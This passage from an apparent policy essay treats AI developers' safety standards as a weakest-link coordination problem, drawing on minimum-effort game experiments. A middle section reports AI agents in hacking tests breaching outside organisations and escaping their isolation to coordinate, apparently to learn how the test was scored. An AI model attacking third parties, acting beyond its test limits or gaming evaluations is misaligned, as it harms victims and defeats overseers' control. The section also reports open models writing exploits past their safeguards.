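It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes UK AISI's result to mean that it is, but he co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. Epoch's general index shows a slightly longer lag in 2026 than before, and its October figure for hacking is at the top of UK AISI's range. The methods differ too much to establish a trend in either direction.

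The leading open models also lag in safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the request had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. These tests used only prompts, so they show the minimum that a determined user could get from the models.

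### What a few months are worth

A lag of several months is useful only if people use it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She accepts that terrorists could misuse advanced AI, but thinks trying to keep a fixed capability from them indefinitely would fail because that capability keeps getting cheaper. She compares it to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch every landowner. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even real nuclear controls, which had a physical bottleneck to target, have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

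Defenders can intervene at several points. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards and limits on release act on the first two links. Adaptation can act on the later links, reducing the damage from a capability that has already spread.

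One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which discourages the attempt. It can train people to recognise such emails and limit who sees sensitive files, so fewer attempts succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so whatever the criminal takes is worth less. For biological threats, Toner suggests screening orders for DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly.

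A made-up example shows how much such work could matter. Suppose an unguarded model would carry a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe if it appeared on the day a dangerous capability first became possible. Defenders start work that day and remove a tenth of the remaining exposure each month. An unguarded model that arrives *m* months later carries a yearly risk of 2% × 0.9^*m*. A follower adds about 1.3% if it arrives after 4 months and about 0.6% if it arrives after 12. The table shows the results for different defender speeds.

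| How fast defenders remove exposure | Follower arrives after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of what remains each month | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 10% of what remains each month | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 20% of what remains each month | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% each month, but half the exposure is permanent | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

If danger falls by a tenth for each month of lag, a careless developer four months behind is about two thirds as dangerous as an equally careless leader. A developer's carelessness therefore matters less when it is behind in capability, but not much less at the lags measured so far. The bottom row represents a field that favours the attacker, as Pilz and colleagues fear biotechnology may. In that row, a further eight months of delay reduces the risk by less than half a percentage point.

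These figures are yearly risks at the moment of arrival. If defenders keep improving at the same pace, the follower that arrives after 4 months adds only about 0.7% risk over its first year. If defenders stop improving once it arrives, the risk stays at 1.3% a year, and nobody can end that risk by switching the model off if its weights are open.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability a little, for instance by releasing open versions later. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, so that defenders can start work before any model has it. In the example, a follower arriving after 4 months poses a 1.3% risk, and a six-month head start for the defenders would cut that to about 0.7%.

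A second careless follower may add little to the risk of misuse, because attackers already have the first one's model. It still adds its own share of accident risk, as in the product formula.

A tenth a month may be optimistic. Even a repair can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Another report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from late October 2026, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Papadatos, a critic of open release interviewed in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action in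 June 2026. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks they did so because they no longer believe anyone can keep these capabilities from malicious users.

Toner does not extend her argument to loss of control. People have long experience adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but not to machines more capable than themselves. The leader may matter most for loss of control, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

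### The leaders' own break-ins

The idea of a buffer assumes that the leaders are careful with their models while they are ahead. But in 2026, the leaders were involved in some of the best-documented cases of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) breaking into other people's computers.

The largest incident involved OpenAI. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability, and moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought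 their main aim was to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

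UK AISI has disclosed that agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests. *Locked Down*, Leicht's commentary on AI and state power, attributes attacks from inside the institute's testing environments to Anthropic's models. If so, responsibility is harder to assign, because a government body was running the test. In practice, a developer's safety standard also depends on how carefully others handle the models it lends them.

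OpenAI and Anthropic are not behind in capability, and both publish safety frameworks. They may appear in the record because they are now the main source of this kind of accident. Their agents are better at breaking into networks than anyone else's, and the two companies run these agents in large numbers on the tests that went wrong. A lagging developer whose model usually stalls halfway through a simulated attack is less likely to break into a real company by mistake, however careless the developer is.

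The other explanation is that leaders look harder for incidents and disclose more of them. In the OpenAI case, the victim noticed the attack and made it public, so it would have become known whoever was responsible. But OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and a developer with poorer records, or less willingness to publish them, might have left the culprit unknown. In Anthropic's case, the public learned of the breaches from the company, more than three months after the earliest tests in question. If each of a less open developer's incidents had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, the developer could have five in a year and still have a 59% chance that none became public.

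Both explanations are probably partly true. The incidents are good evidence that a leader can be the least careful developer that matters, because while only its agents are capable of an attack, no other developer's standards affect the risk of one. But they don't give us much reason to think followers are safer. To judge that, we would need to know how many incidents outsiders detect for every thousand hours each developer's agents run. We can also learn almost nothing from the incidents about deliberate misuse of open models, which people can run on private machines where no developer sees what they do.

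Open models can also help the victims of attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

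## What do people do when the lowest effort decides everyone's payoff?

A group under a weakest-link rule may settle at high effort or at low effort, and theory alone does not determine which. Economists have studied this in the laboratory with the minimum-effort game, in which each player pays for his own effort and earns a reward that depends on the lowest effort in the group.

If player *i* chooses effort *e*ᵢ, he earns:

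πᵢ = *a* × min(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) − *b* × *e*ᵢ + *c*

Here *a* is what each player gains when the lowest effort rises by one unit, *b* is what a player pays for each unit of his own effort, and *c* is a fixed payment. If *b* is positive and *a* is larger than *b*, every outcome in which all the players choose the same effort is a Nash equilibrium. A player who alone raises his effort by one unit pays *b* without raising the minimum, while one who lowers it by one unit saves *b* but also lowers the minimum, for a net loss of *a* − *b*. Unequal efforts are not an equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum can save money by reducing his effort to it.

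When everyone chooses the same effort *e*, each player earns (*a* − *b*)*e* + *c*, so everyone prefers the equilibria with higher effort. There are also equilibria in which players randomise. *The Optimal Strategy in the Minimum Effort Game* (Cartwright, 2018) proves that in each of these, every player randomises between the same two efforts. With seven possible efforts, that makes 28 equilibria in total, including the seven in which nobody randomises.

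### Groups of 14 to 16

The best-known experiment is by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16. Each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, then learned the lowest number chosen, and the same group played again. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the payoffs, which follow from *a* = $0.20, *b* = $0.10 and *c* = $0.60. The table shows some of them.

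| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.90 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| 5 | – | $1.10 | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| 3 | – | – | $0.90 | $0.50 |
| 1 | – | – | – | $0.70 |

Most subjects began fairly high. According to the first-round figures Cartwright collects, 33 of the 107 people in these large groups chose 7 and two chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1, and it was the most common choice in every group.

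In most of the groups, the experimenters then made effort free by setting *b* to zero. According to Crawford, 84% of subjects chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round, so they evidently understood the game. When the cost returned, effort collapsed faster than it had the first time despite this experience, and 84% of subjects were choosing 1 within five rounds.

These players all had the same payoffs and would all have earned the most at 7, so the fall to 1 did not come from anyone preferring low effort. The laboratory game is easier than the developers' situation because, unlike the models of Gan and Polborn, it offers no prize for getting ahead of the others. But it is also harder because the students could not talk to each other.

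Some of the same students went on to play in pairs (in one case a group of three) for the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90% of subjects reached 7 within seven rounds, even though they had just been through two collapses. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. Crawford suggests that only players in fixed pairs tried to influence their partner's next choice. Each pair learned only the lower of its two numbers, so a player who chose low could not see that his partner was staying at 7. But if he then tried a higher number, the minimum rose with it, and he learned that the increase was safe. In a group of 15, one person staying at 7 does not change what the others are paid.

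In a few sessions the experimenters announced everyone's effort instead of only the lowest, but this seems to have made little difference. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing developers' standards would be enough to raise the lowest ones.

### How sure of the others a player has to be

Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, and let *P* be the chance that they all choose 7. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 with probability *P* and $0.10 otherwise, or $0.10 + $1.20 × *P* on average. Choosing 1 earns $0.70 for certain. So 7 earns at least as much as 1 on average if *P* is at least one half. No number in between earns more on average than both 7 and 1, because each extra unit of effort changes the expected payoff by the same amount.

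For other payoffs the threshold is *b*/*a*, the ratio of cost to benefit. If the player thinks the others choose independently, and each chooses 7 with probability *p*, he needs:

*p*^(*n*−1) ≥ *b*/*a*

This calculation gave 87% for the six-player version of Brooks's game. The table shows how confident he needs to be in each of the other players.

| Cost as a share of benefit (*b*/*a*) | One other player | Five others | Fourteen others |
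|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| 1/2 (the 1990 experiment) | 50% | 87% | 95% |
| 1/10 | 10% | 63% | 85% |
| 1/100 | 1% | 40% | 72% |

Cartwright shows that the same threshold applies to every step on the scale. Going from 4 to 5, for example, is worthwhile if the chance that all the others choose at least 5 is *b*/*a* or more, no matter how far below 5 they might otherwise fall.

People do not seem to make this calculation at the start. Cartwright sees no systematic difference between groups of 2 and groups of 16 in the first-round choices of 267 subjects from several experiments. In the large groups of 1990, about 72% of subjects started at 5 or higher. But at that rate, the chance that everyone else chooses 5 or higher is 72% with one partner and about 1% with fourteen others. Almost every large group therefore learns after one round that somebody chose below 5. When the benefit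 is twice the cost, as usual, the best effort against the pooled first-round choices is 5 in a pair, 3 in a group of three or four, and 1 or close to it in anything larger.

A bigger benefit would help, but the benefit needed rises steeply with group size. If six players make typical first-round choices, Cartwright's formula implies that the benefit must be more than 20 times the cost before 5 becomes the best effort. For 15 players it must be several thousand times the cost, and no experiment has used a ratio close to that.

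The ratio for AI may be large, since a catastrophe would do far more harm than a few months' delay. But as in Varian's model, the developer counts only its own share of the damage, so the ratio it acts on could be much smaller than the public's.

### Why effort falls

Nash equilibrium doesn't predict the fall, because everyone choosing 7 is as much an equilibrium as everyone choosing 1. The usual ways of ruling out fragile equilibria don't help either, since at each of the seven a player who deviates alone is strictly worse off. Payoff dominance, a well-known principle, selects the equilibrium that is best for everyone, but the large groups in the 1990 experiment moved toward the worst one.

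Risk dominance, an idea from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, compares how much players lose from mistakes. If two players are both at a low effort, one who goes a unit higher alone loses *b*. If both are at a high effort, one who goes a unit lower alone loses *a* − *b*. The low effort is risk dominant when the first loss is larger, which happens when *b* is more than half of *a*.

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, extend this comparison to larger groups using a potential, a single function of everyone's efforts that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff when only that player changes effort. Here it equals *a* times the lowest effort minus *b* times the sum of all the efforts. When all *n* players choose the same effort *e*, the potential is (*a* − *nb*)*e*, which is largest at the highest effort if *n* is below *a*/*b* and at the lowest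 effort if *n* is above it.

With *a*/*b* at 2, the groups of 14 to 16 were far above the threshold and the pairs were exactly at it, which fits the drift among changing partners. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, judge that experiments tend to support the rule. Under it, six players would need a benefit of more than six times the cost, much less than the 20 from Cartwright's formula, which gives the best reply to first-time players, many of whom start in the middle of the scale.

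The potential picks out an equilibrium but doesn't explain how players reach it. Crawford takes an explanation from evolutionary biology, in which strategies that earn more become more common. His simplified game has two effort levels, 1 and 2. Everyone earns 2 if all choose 2, and a player who chooses 1 always earns 1. A player who chooses 2 when anyone else chooses 1 earns nothing.

Suppose everyone in a large group chooses effort 2, and then one person slips to effort 1. His earnings fall from 2 to 1, and everyone else's fall to zero. Effort 1 now earns more than effort 2, so others switch to it, and nothing brings them back. If the same people meet in random pairs instead, one person's slip affects only one other person, his current partner. Effort 2 still earns more on average as long as more than half of the population chooses it, so either effort can last, depending on how many people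 choose each at the start.

Crawford does not take the biology literally, since people learn from experience and try to anticipate one another. His full explanation relies mainly on players' uncertainty about what the others will do. The simple version still gets the main contrast right, which is that effort always falls in large groups but may not in pairs.

Goeree and Holt start from the fact that people make mistakes. In their model, players can choose any effort, but they choose the more profitable ones more often. Setting *a* to 1, the pattern of choices satisfies:

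μ*f*′(*e*) = *f*(*e*) × [(1 − *F*(*e*))^(*n*−1) − *b*]

Here *f*(*e*) is how often players choose an effort near *e*, *F*(*e*) is the share who choose less than *e*, and μ (mu) measures how erratic they are. The square bracket contains the expected return to a little more effort, which is the chance that everyone else's effort is higher, minus the cost. Unlike Nash equilibrium, this model has a single solution, in which effort falls as the cost rises. In the randomising equilibria, rather absurdly, a higher cost makes the higher effort more likely.

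To test the model, Goeree and Holt had students at the University of Virginia play for ten rounds in changing pairs. Players chose an effort from 110 to 170 cents, and each unit of effort cost a quarter of a cent in one group and three quarters of a cent in the other. At either cost, any effort level is an equilibrium if both players choose it. The two groups chose similar efforts at first but differed clearly by the fifth round. Over the last three rounds, effort averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost, compared with the model's predictions of 154 and 126.

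That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Goeree and Holt had estimated μ from the same data. For a better test, they used that estimate to forecast the average effort in groups of three, which came to 154 at a cost of 0.1 and 129 at a cost of 0.5. The high-cost session ended close to its forecast. In the low-cost session, effort rose further than forecast and stayed at the maximum after the seventh round. There was only one session at each cost, but the direction was right both times.

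Not everyone plays defensively, however. In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked players in every round what minimum effort they expected from the others, and found that many systematically chose a higher effort than that. These players may be trying to lead the group to higher effort, and effort falls when too few of the others follow.

### Repeating the experiment

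The fall to the lowest effort is one of the better-established results in experimental economics. Devetag and Ortmann's *When and Why?* (2006) lists several teams that reproduced it with the original payoffs and groups of 6 to 14, and others that did so with similar payoffs. The largest loss seems to come while groups are still small. In Knez and Camerer's experiments, as Goeree and Holt report them, results got steadily worse as groups grew, and the biggest drop was from two players to three.

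Devetag and Ortmann still conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, read the literature as showing "overwhelmingly" that people can't reach the best equilibrium, especially in larger groups. They disagree partly because Devetag and Ortmann count experiments designed to make the game easier, for instance by letting players communicate or by raising the payoff for high effort. In one experiment they describe, players could choose among 101 levels of effort instead of seven, so a small increase risked little, and players tended to try higher levels. Players also had twice as many rounds, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

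Riedl and colleagues seem to have the better summary of the plain game when it has more than a few players and a benefit around twice the cost. The result is even starker when payoffs are less generous. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, which used payoffs that earlier researchers had designed to produce failure, groups without a leader converged on the lowest effort.

More rounds could help, because players have longer to earn back what they sacrifice early on. Berninghaus and Ehrhart found evidence of this in 1998, using groups of eight. One of six groups had reached the best equilibrium by the end of a 10-round game, compared with three of six after 30 rounds and five of six after 90. With so few groups, though, a gap as wide as one versus five would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if length made no difference. The longer games also paid less per round, to keep total earnings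 the same, so players may have felt freer to experiment.

Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, separated the two explanations. They ran 78 groups of four in Copenhagen, for 10 or 50 rounds, with stakes per round that were five times higher in some groups than in others. Neither change made a noticeable difference:

| | Groups that reached the best equilibrium |
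|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 3 of 38 |
| 50 rounds | 4 of 40 |
| Low stakes | 4 of 36 |
| High stakes | 3 of 42 |

Only two of the 40 long-running groups started below the highest effort level and later reached it. Players at the group minimum raised their effort in the following round 62% of the time in Berninghaus and Ehrhart's longest games, but in Gärtner and colleagues' 50-round games they did so 8% of the time at high stakes and 19% at low stakes. When the experimenters announced a fresh start, effort jumped, but it fell again within a few rounds.

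The newer study is much larger and had a better than 94% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Berninghaus and Ehrhart found between 10 and 30 rounds. But it used a lower benefit, 1.5 times the cost. The older study also automatically repeated a player's previous choice if he ran out of time, which may have kept some people at high effort. Still, it would be unwise to expect a low standard among developers to correct itself with time.

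The most striking exception to the usual result also comes from Copenhagen. In *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, Engelmann and Normann (2010) found that even groups of six often reached the best equilibrium, and that groups with a higher share of Danes had higher minimum efforts. The potential rule predicts the lowest effort for six players at these payoffs, so something about the players must have outweighed the incentives.

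Gärtner and colleagues chose the lower benefit partly because they expected Danes to do well. Their Danish subjects did start higher, but groups with more Danes did not end higher. The lower benefit does not obviously explain this, because the groups were also smaller. At a benefit of 1.5 times the cost, a player needs about 87% confidence in each of three others, almost exactly what a player in a group of six needs at the usual benefit of twice the cost.

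Gärtner and colleagues also measured personal traits. Danish subjects reported more trust than the others, and trusting people started with higher effort and were more willing to stay above the previous round's minimum. However, the only trait that significantly predicted a group's final minimum was its average score on a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer.

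## What has lifted experimental groups off the lowest effort?

The students whose effort fell to 1 would all have earned more if everyone had chosen 7, and experimenters have since tried many ways to get groups to do so. The changes that work either make high effort less risky or make low effort costly to the person who chooses it. The difference matters for AI developers because making high effort less risky does little to sway a developer that gains by being less careful than its rivals.

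### Choosing partners

One of the most complete successes came from letting players choose their partners. Riedl and colleagues ran the 1990 game for 30 rounds at Maastricht University, in groups of 8 and 24. In some groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In others, each player chose an effort and proposed links to other players, and a link formed only if both wanted it. A player's reward then depended on the lowest effort among himself and his partners, and his earnings shrank in proportion if he had fewer partners.

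| Average over 30 rounds | 8 players, fixed | 8 players, free choice | 24 players, fixed | 24 players, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 4.0 | 6.9 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Lowest effort in the group | 2.9 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Group earnings per round (points) | 630 | 913 | 1,493 | 2,444 |

Free choice raised earnings by 45% in the smaller groups and 64% in the larger ones. Each rule had only three groups of 24, but the two sets did not overlap.

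Exclusion worked because it protected the earnings of careful players and punished careless ones. Suppose seven players in a group of eight choose 7 and one chooses 1. In a fixed group, each of the seven earns 10 points. If they all drop the eighth player, each keeps six of seven possible partners and earns six sevenths of 130, or about 111 points, while the eighth player's earnings fall from 70 to nothing. Even a player with only four partners left, all choosing 7, earns 74 by choosing 7, which is more than the 70 each player would get if everyone chose 1.

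Players dropped a partner in 38.5% of cases where that partner's effort was below their own and the lowest among their partners, compared with 0.6% of cases where the partner had matched or exceeded their effort. About 72% of the lowest-effort players who were dropped by a partner this way then raised their effort. Some might have done so anyway, but too few low-effort players escaped exclusion altogether for a proper comparison.

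Exclusion was also mostly temporary. In the groups of 24, the share of possible links in place fell from 88% to 59% by the third round, but it was 97% or more from the eleventh round on. One player who kept lowering his effort never fully got back into the network.

### Growing slowly and paying more

Roberto Weber's 2006 experiment, which Riedl and colleagues summarise, started with small groups and added players gradually. Groups of up to 9 reliably stayed above the lowest effort, although they rarely held the highest. About a third of the groups that grew to 12 players sometimes reached the highest effort.

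Slow growth reduces the number of people a player has to worry about at once. At the usual payoffs, when twelve strangers start together, each needs about 94% confidence in every other player. If eleven players already trust one another completely and doubt only a newcomer, 50% confidence in him is enough. The newcomer can also look at the group's record before he chooses.

In 2006, Jordi Brandts and David Cooper also raised the reward for the group's lowest effort. Effort in their groups of four rose, though not always to the top, and it could stay up after they cut the reward again. With a larger reward, a player needs less confidence that the others will also choose high effort. In a group of four, raising the benefit from twice the cost of effort to four times the cost lowers the confidence needed in each of the other three from 79% to 63%. Once everyone has seen high effort succeed,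 that experience can keep effort high without the larger reward.

Raising the cost of effort lowers the effort players choose, as in Goeree and Holt's experiment. In *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, Myung and Romero (2013) found that it also makes players settle on an equilibrium sooner. If developers behave the same way, there is least time to prevent a slide toward the lowest effort on the most burdensome precautions.

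### Competing with another group

Another remedy is to have two groups compete, so that low effort is no longer safe. In *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) had groups of seven students in Barcelona play ten rounds. The group with the higher minimum effort earned the usual payoffs, and the other group earned nothing. If they tied, both earned half the usual payoffs.

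In the ordinary game, a player who chooses 1 is sure of 70 points. When two groups compete, he gets 35 at best, because his group can't do better than tie, and he gets nothing if the other group has a higher minimum. In the last round, effort averaged 5.3 in the competing groups and about 2.5 in groups that did not compete. All seven players chose 7 in that round in three of the twelve competing groups and in none of the eighteen others.

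Bornstein and colleagues also tried a milder version in which both groups earned the usual payoffs and the winners received a bonus. Effort in the last round averaged 4.0. The average minimum was 3.5, which was not reliably higher than in groups without competition. Telling each group how the other had done, with no money at stake, made no difference, which is further evidence against relying only on published comparisons of safety standards.

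### Talk, and talk that binds

Riedl and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that communication and leadership bring only very small groups to the highest effort, with mixed results in somewhat larger ones. A player who promises to choose 7 loses nothing by breaking the promise, and in a large group one broken promise wastes everyone else's effort.

Groups can coordinate better when players take their own words more seriously. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players to sign a voluntary truth-telling oath before they exchanged messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50%, and the messages became more truthful.

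Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, let players commit gradually while they talked. In theory, this makes the best outcome the only equilibrium, and groups in the laboratory did better with it than with several kinds of non-binding talk.

A simplified example shows how gradual commitment can help. Suppose players post an effort and can keep revising it, but the chance to revise may end at any moment. A player who posts 7 early risks little, because he will probably have time to lower it if nobody follows. The others know that his 7 might become final, so they have more reason to trust it than a promise. Once everyone has posted 7, nobody gains by switching to another effort.

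Seeing other players' choices can partly replace communication. Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, found that almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when players could see everyone's choices in real time. When players could see only their immediate neighbours in a circle, they did no better than players who saw no one's choices. In the 1990 experiment, announcing everyone's effort after each round made little difference, so the timing of the information seems to matter as well as its completeness.

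Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) tested the closest laboratory equivalent of a treaty in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*. Groups of eight could not exclude anyone, but players could volunteer to join an agreement. It took effect only if every volunteer confirmed after learning how many had volunteered. Each member then proposed an effort level, and the lowest proposal automatically applied to all members. If everyone joins, a member can safely propose 7, because if someone else proposes 3, everyone pays only for 3.

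The average minimum effort over the ten rounds was 4.4 with the agreement and 1.5 without it. In a version that paid nothing to anyone whose effort was above the minimum, the figures were 3.5 and 1.7, a difference that could have been due to chance.

All eight players belonged to the agreement in fewer than half of the rounds, and in those rounds the average minimum was still only 5.6. Some people evidently proposed low numbers even though high ones carried no risk. In Caparrós and colleagues' model, as players make fewer mistakes, a single outsider is enough to pull everyone's effort back towards 1, because members still bear the risk that the outsider will choose a low effort.

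### Who depends on whom

In the usual game, each player's reward depends on everyone's effort. Experimenters in Sydney introduced one-way links, so that one player's reward could depend on another's effort without the reverse being true. The groups had six players, and the benefit of a higher minimum was only 1.5 times the cost of effort, a less favorable ratio than in the 1990 experiment.

When the links formed a chain of command, effort in the last round averaged 6.5 if each player depended on only one other, and 6.7 if each depended on everyone earlier in the chain. The first player depends on nobody, so they can choose 7 without risk. The second can then count on the first, and so on down the chain.

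The experimenters then added a single link that made the first player depend on the last. This created a loop, in which one player's doubts can spread to the others and come back to him. Average effort fell from 6.7 to 2.1 in the densely linked groups. It fell less in the sparsely linked groups, to 4.9.

Friendship can also support high effort. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022), in *Measuring "Group Cohesion" to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, recruited groups of four friends and privately asked each person how close they felt to each of the others. Each group's cohesion score was the average of these answers. The groups then played a version of the game with payoffs harsh enough that strangers would be expected to fail.

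Groups that scored low on closeness usually fell quickly to the worst equilibrium, while those that scored high typically reached better ones. A second, pre-registered experiment found the same pattern. Gächter and colleagues attribute most of the effect to what friends expect of one another and only a small part to generosity. They caution that these are correlations. Close groups may differ from others in ways the experimenters did not measure.

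### How developers differ from the students

Frontier AI developers have some advantages over the players in these experiments. There are few of them, they know who the others are, and they can talk in public as often as they like. Even a group of six needs a lot of mutual confidence, but its members can build it over years. They can also commit in stages, for example by first agreeing on a shared test and later agreeing to act on its results.

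But developers know much less about each other's efforts than the players did in Riedl and colleagues' experiment, where each player could look up the complete history of everyone in the group, including people he had no links with. An outsider can read a developer's safety framework, but can't easily tell how thoroughly the company tested a model or whether it ignored a worrying result. Deck and Nikiforakis's experiment suggests that partial visibility may not help much.

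Developers' interests also differ, whereas the students only had to trust one another. If one developer prefers a level of 2 because caution is more burdensome for it, as in Varian's model, trusting the others more will not make it choose a higher level. Under Caparrós and colleagues' agreement, it could join, propose 2 and hold every other member to 2.

Developers also cannot easily arrange themselves in a chain, because under a weakest-link rule for a global catastrophe, each company is exposed to every other company's carelessness. This arrangement is the densely linked loop, in which effort fell furthest. A chain is more realistic for narrower risks, such as those that pass from a cloud provider to the developers that rent its machines.

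### When carelessness pays

The largest difference is that a less careful developer may win the race. The table shows two developers that each choose to be careful or careless. In each cell, the first number is the row developer's payoff and the second is its rival's. As in Brooks's game, being careful subtracts 1 from a developer's payoff, and both being careful adds 2 to each payoff. This game adds a race bonus, *r*, for a developer that is less careful than its rival.

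| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 1, 1 | −1, *r* |
| **Developer is careless** | *r*, −1 | 0, 0 |

If *r* is zero, this is the earlier game of trust, with its two equilibria. If *r* is 2, a developer with a careful rival earns 2 by being careless and only 1 by being careful. With a careless rival, it earns 0 by being careless and loses 1 by being careful. Carelessness is better in either case, so mutual care is no longer an equilibrium. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, since both developers would still prefer mutual care to mutual carelessness.

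The careful equilibrium disappears as soon as *r* is greater than 1. A smaller bonus does damage too, because it makes care depend on more trust. If the developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, care earns 2*p* − 1 on average and carelessness earns *rp*. Care is at least as good when:

*p* ≥ 1/(2 − *r*)

The developer needs 50% confidence in its rival with no bonus, 67% with a bonus of 0.5, and 83% with a bonus of 0.8.

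Friendship, slow growth, oaths and better information all make a player more confident that others will choose high effort. That confidence is not enough when *r* is above 1, because carelessness then has the higher payoff even for a developer that is certain its rival will be careful. Information could still help developers who expect to deal with each other for years, because each could respond to the other's lapses if it noticed them.

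An agreement like the one in Caparrós and colleagues' experiment would do better, provided that neither developer could break it and that it took effect only once both had signed. A developer that refused to sign would then get a payoff of 0 instead of 1. If the agreement bound the other developer anyway, the one that refused could get *r*.

Remedies that penalize low effort counter the bonus directly. If careless developers lose *d* through fines or departing customers, and *r* is 2, any *d* above 1 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Bornstein and colleagues' competition worked this way, but its prize went to the more careful group. A contest between companies or countries to build the strongest model could reward the less careful one.

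### Exclusion when the harm is global

Exclusion did well in Maastricht because it took money away from the low-effort player and stopped his effort from affecting the people who had dropped him. With AI, only the first is generally possible. If other companies refuse to work with a careless developer, its model can still help somebody make a biological weapon, and the resulting pandemic would reach those companies too.

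The change reverses the incentive to exclude. In the earlier example of seven players at 7 and one at 1, if the excluded player's effort still set everyone's minimum, each of the seven would earn six sevenths of 10 points after dropping him, or 8.6 instead of 10. They would be giving up points to punish him and would be no safer until he changed his behaviour.

In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) tested almost exactly this case. Students in Valencia played in teams of four for 20 rounds, and each decided how much of an allowance to contribute. Whenever contributions differed, the lowest contributor received none of the shared benefit, but his contribution still determined its size for the others.

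| Rule | Ordinary game | Lowest contributor excluded | Excluded share goes to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 22% | 44% | 77% |
| Average of all contributions | 31% | 88% | 97% |

The figures are average contributions as a share of the allowance. Under the weakest-link rule, exclusion alone seems to double contributions, but with six teams in each condition the difference could be chance. The teams' total earnings were 52% of the maximum with or without exclusion. The lowest contribution still determined the benefit that high contributors received, and some of them soon cut back.

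Giving the excluded player's share to the others clearly raised earnings, to 72% of the maximum. The AI equivalent would be a careless developer losing its customers to more careful rivals, which would make care profitable even while the careless developer's model remained dangerous.

Exclusion alone was much more effective when the shared benefit depended on the average contribution, which is a form of summation. The excluded player's low contribution still counted toward the average, but so did everyone else's higher ones. Cutting a careless developer off from customers or partners may therefore work better against risks that add up across companies, such as separate accidents, than against misuse by attackers who can all switch to the least guarded model.

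## What do developers' policies say about rivals' safeguards?

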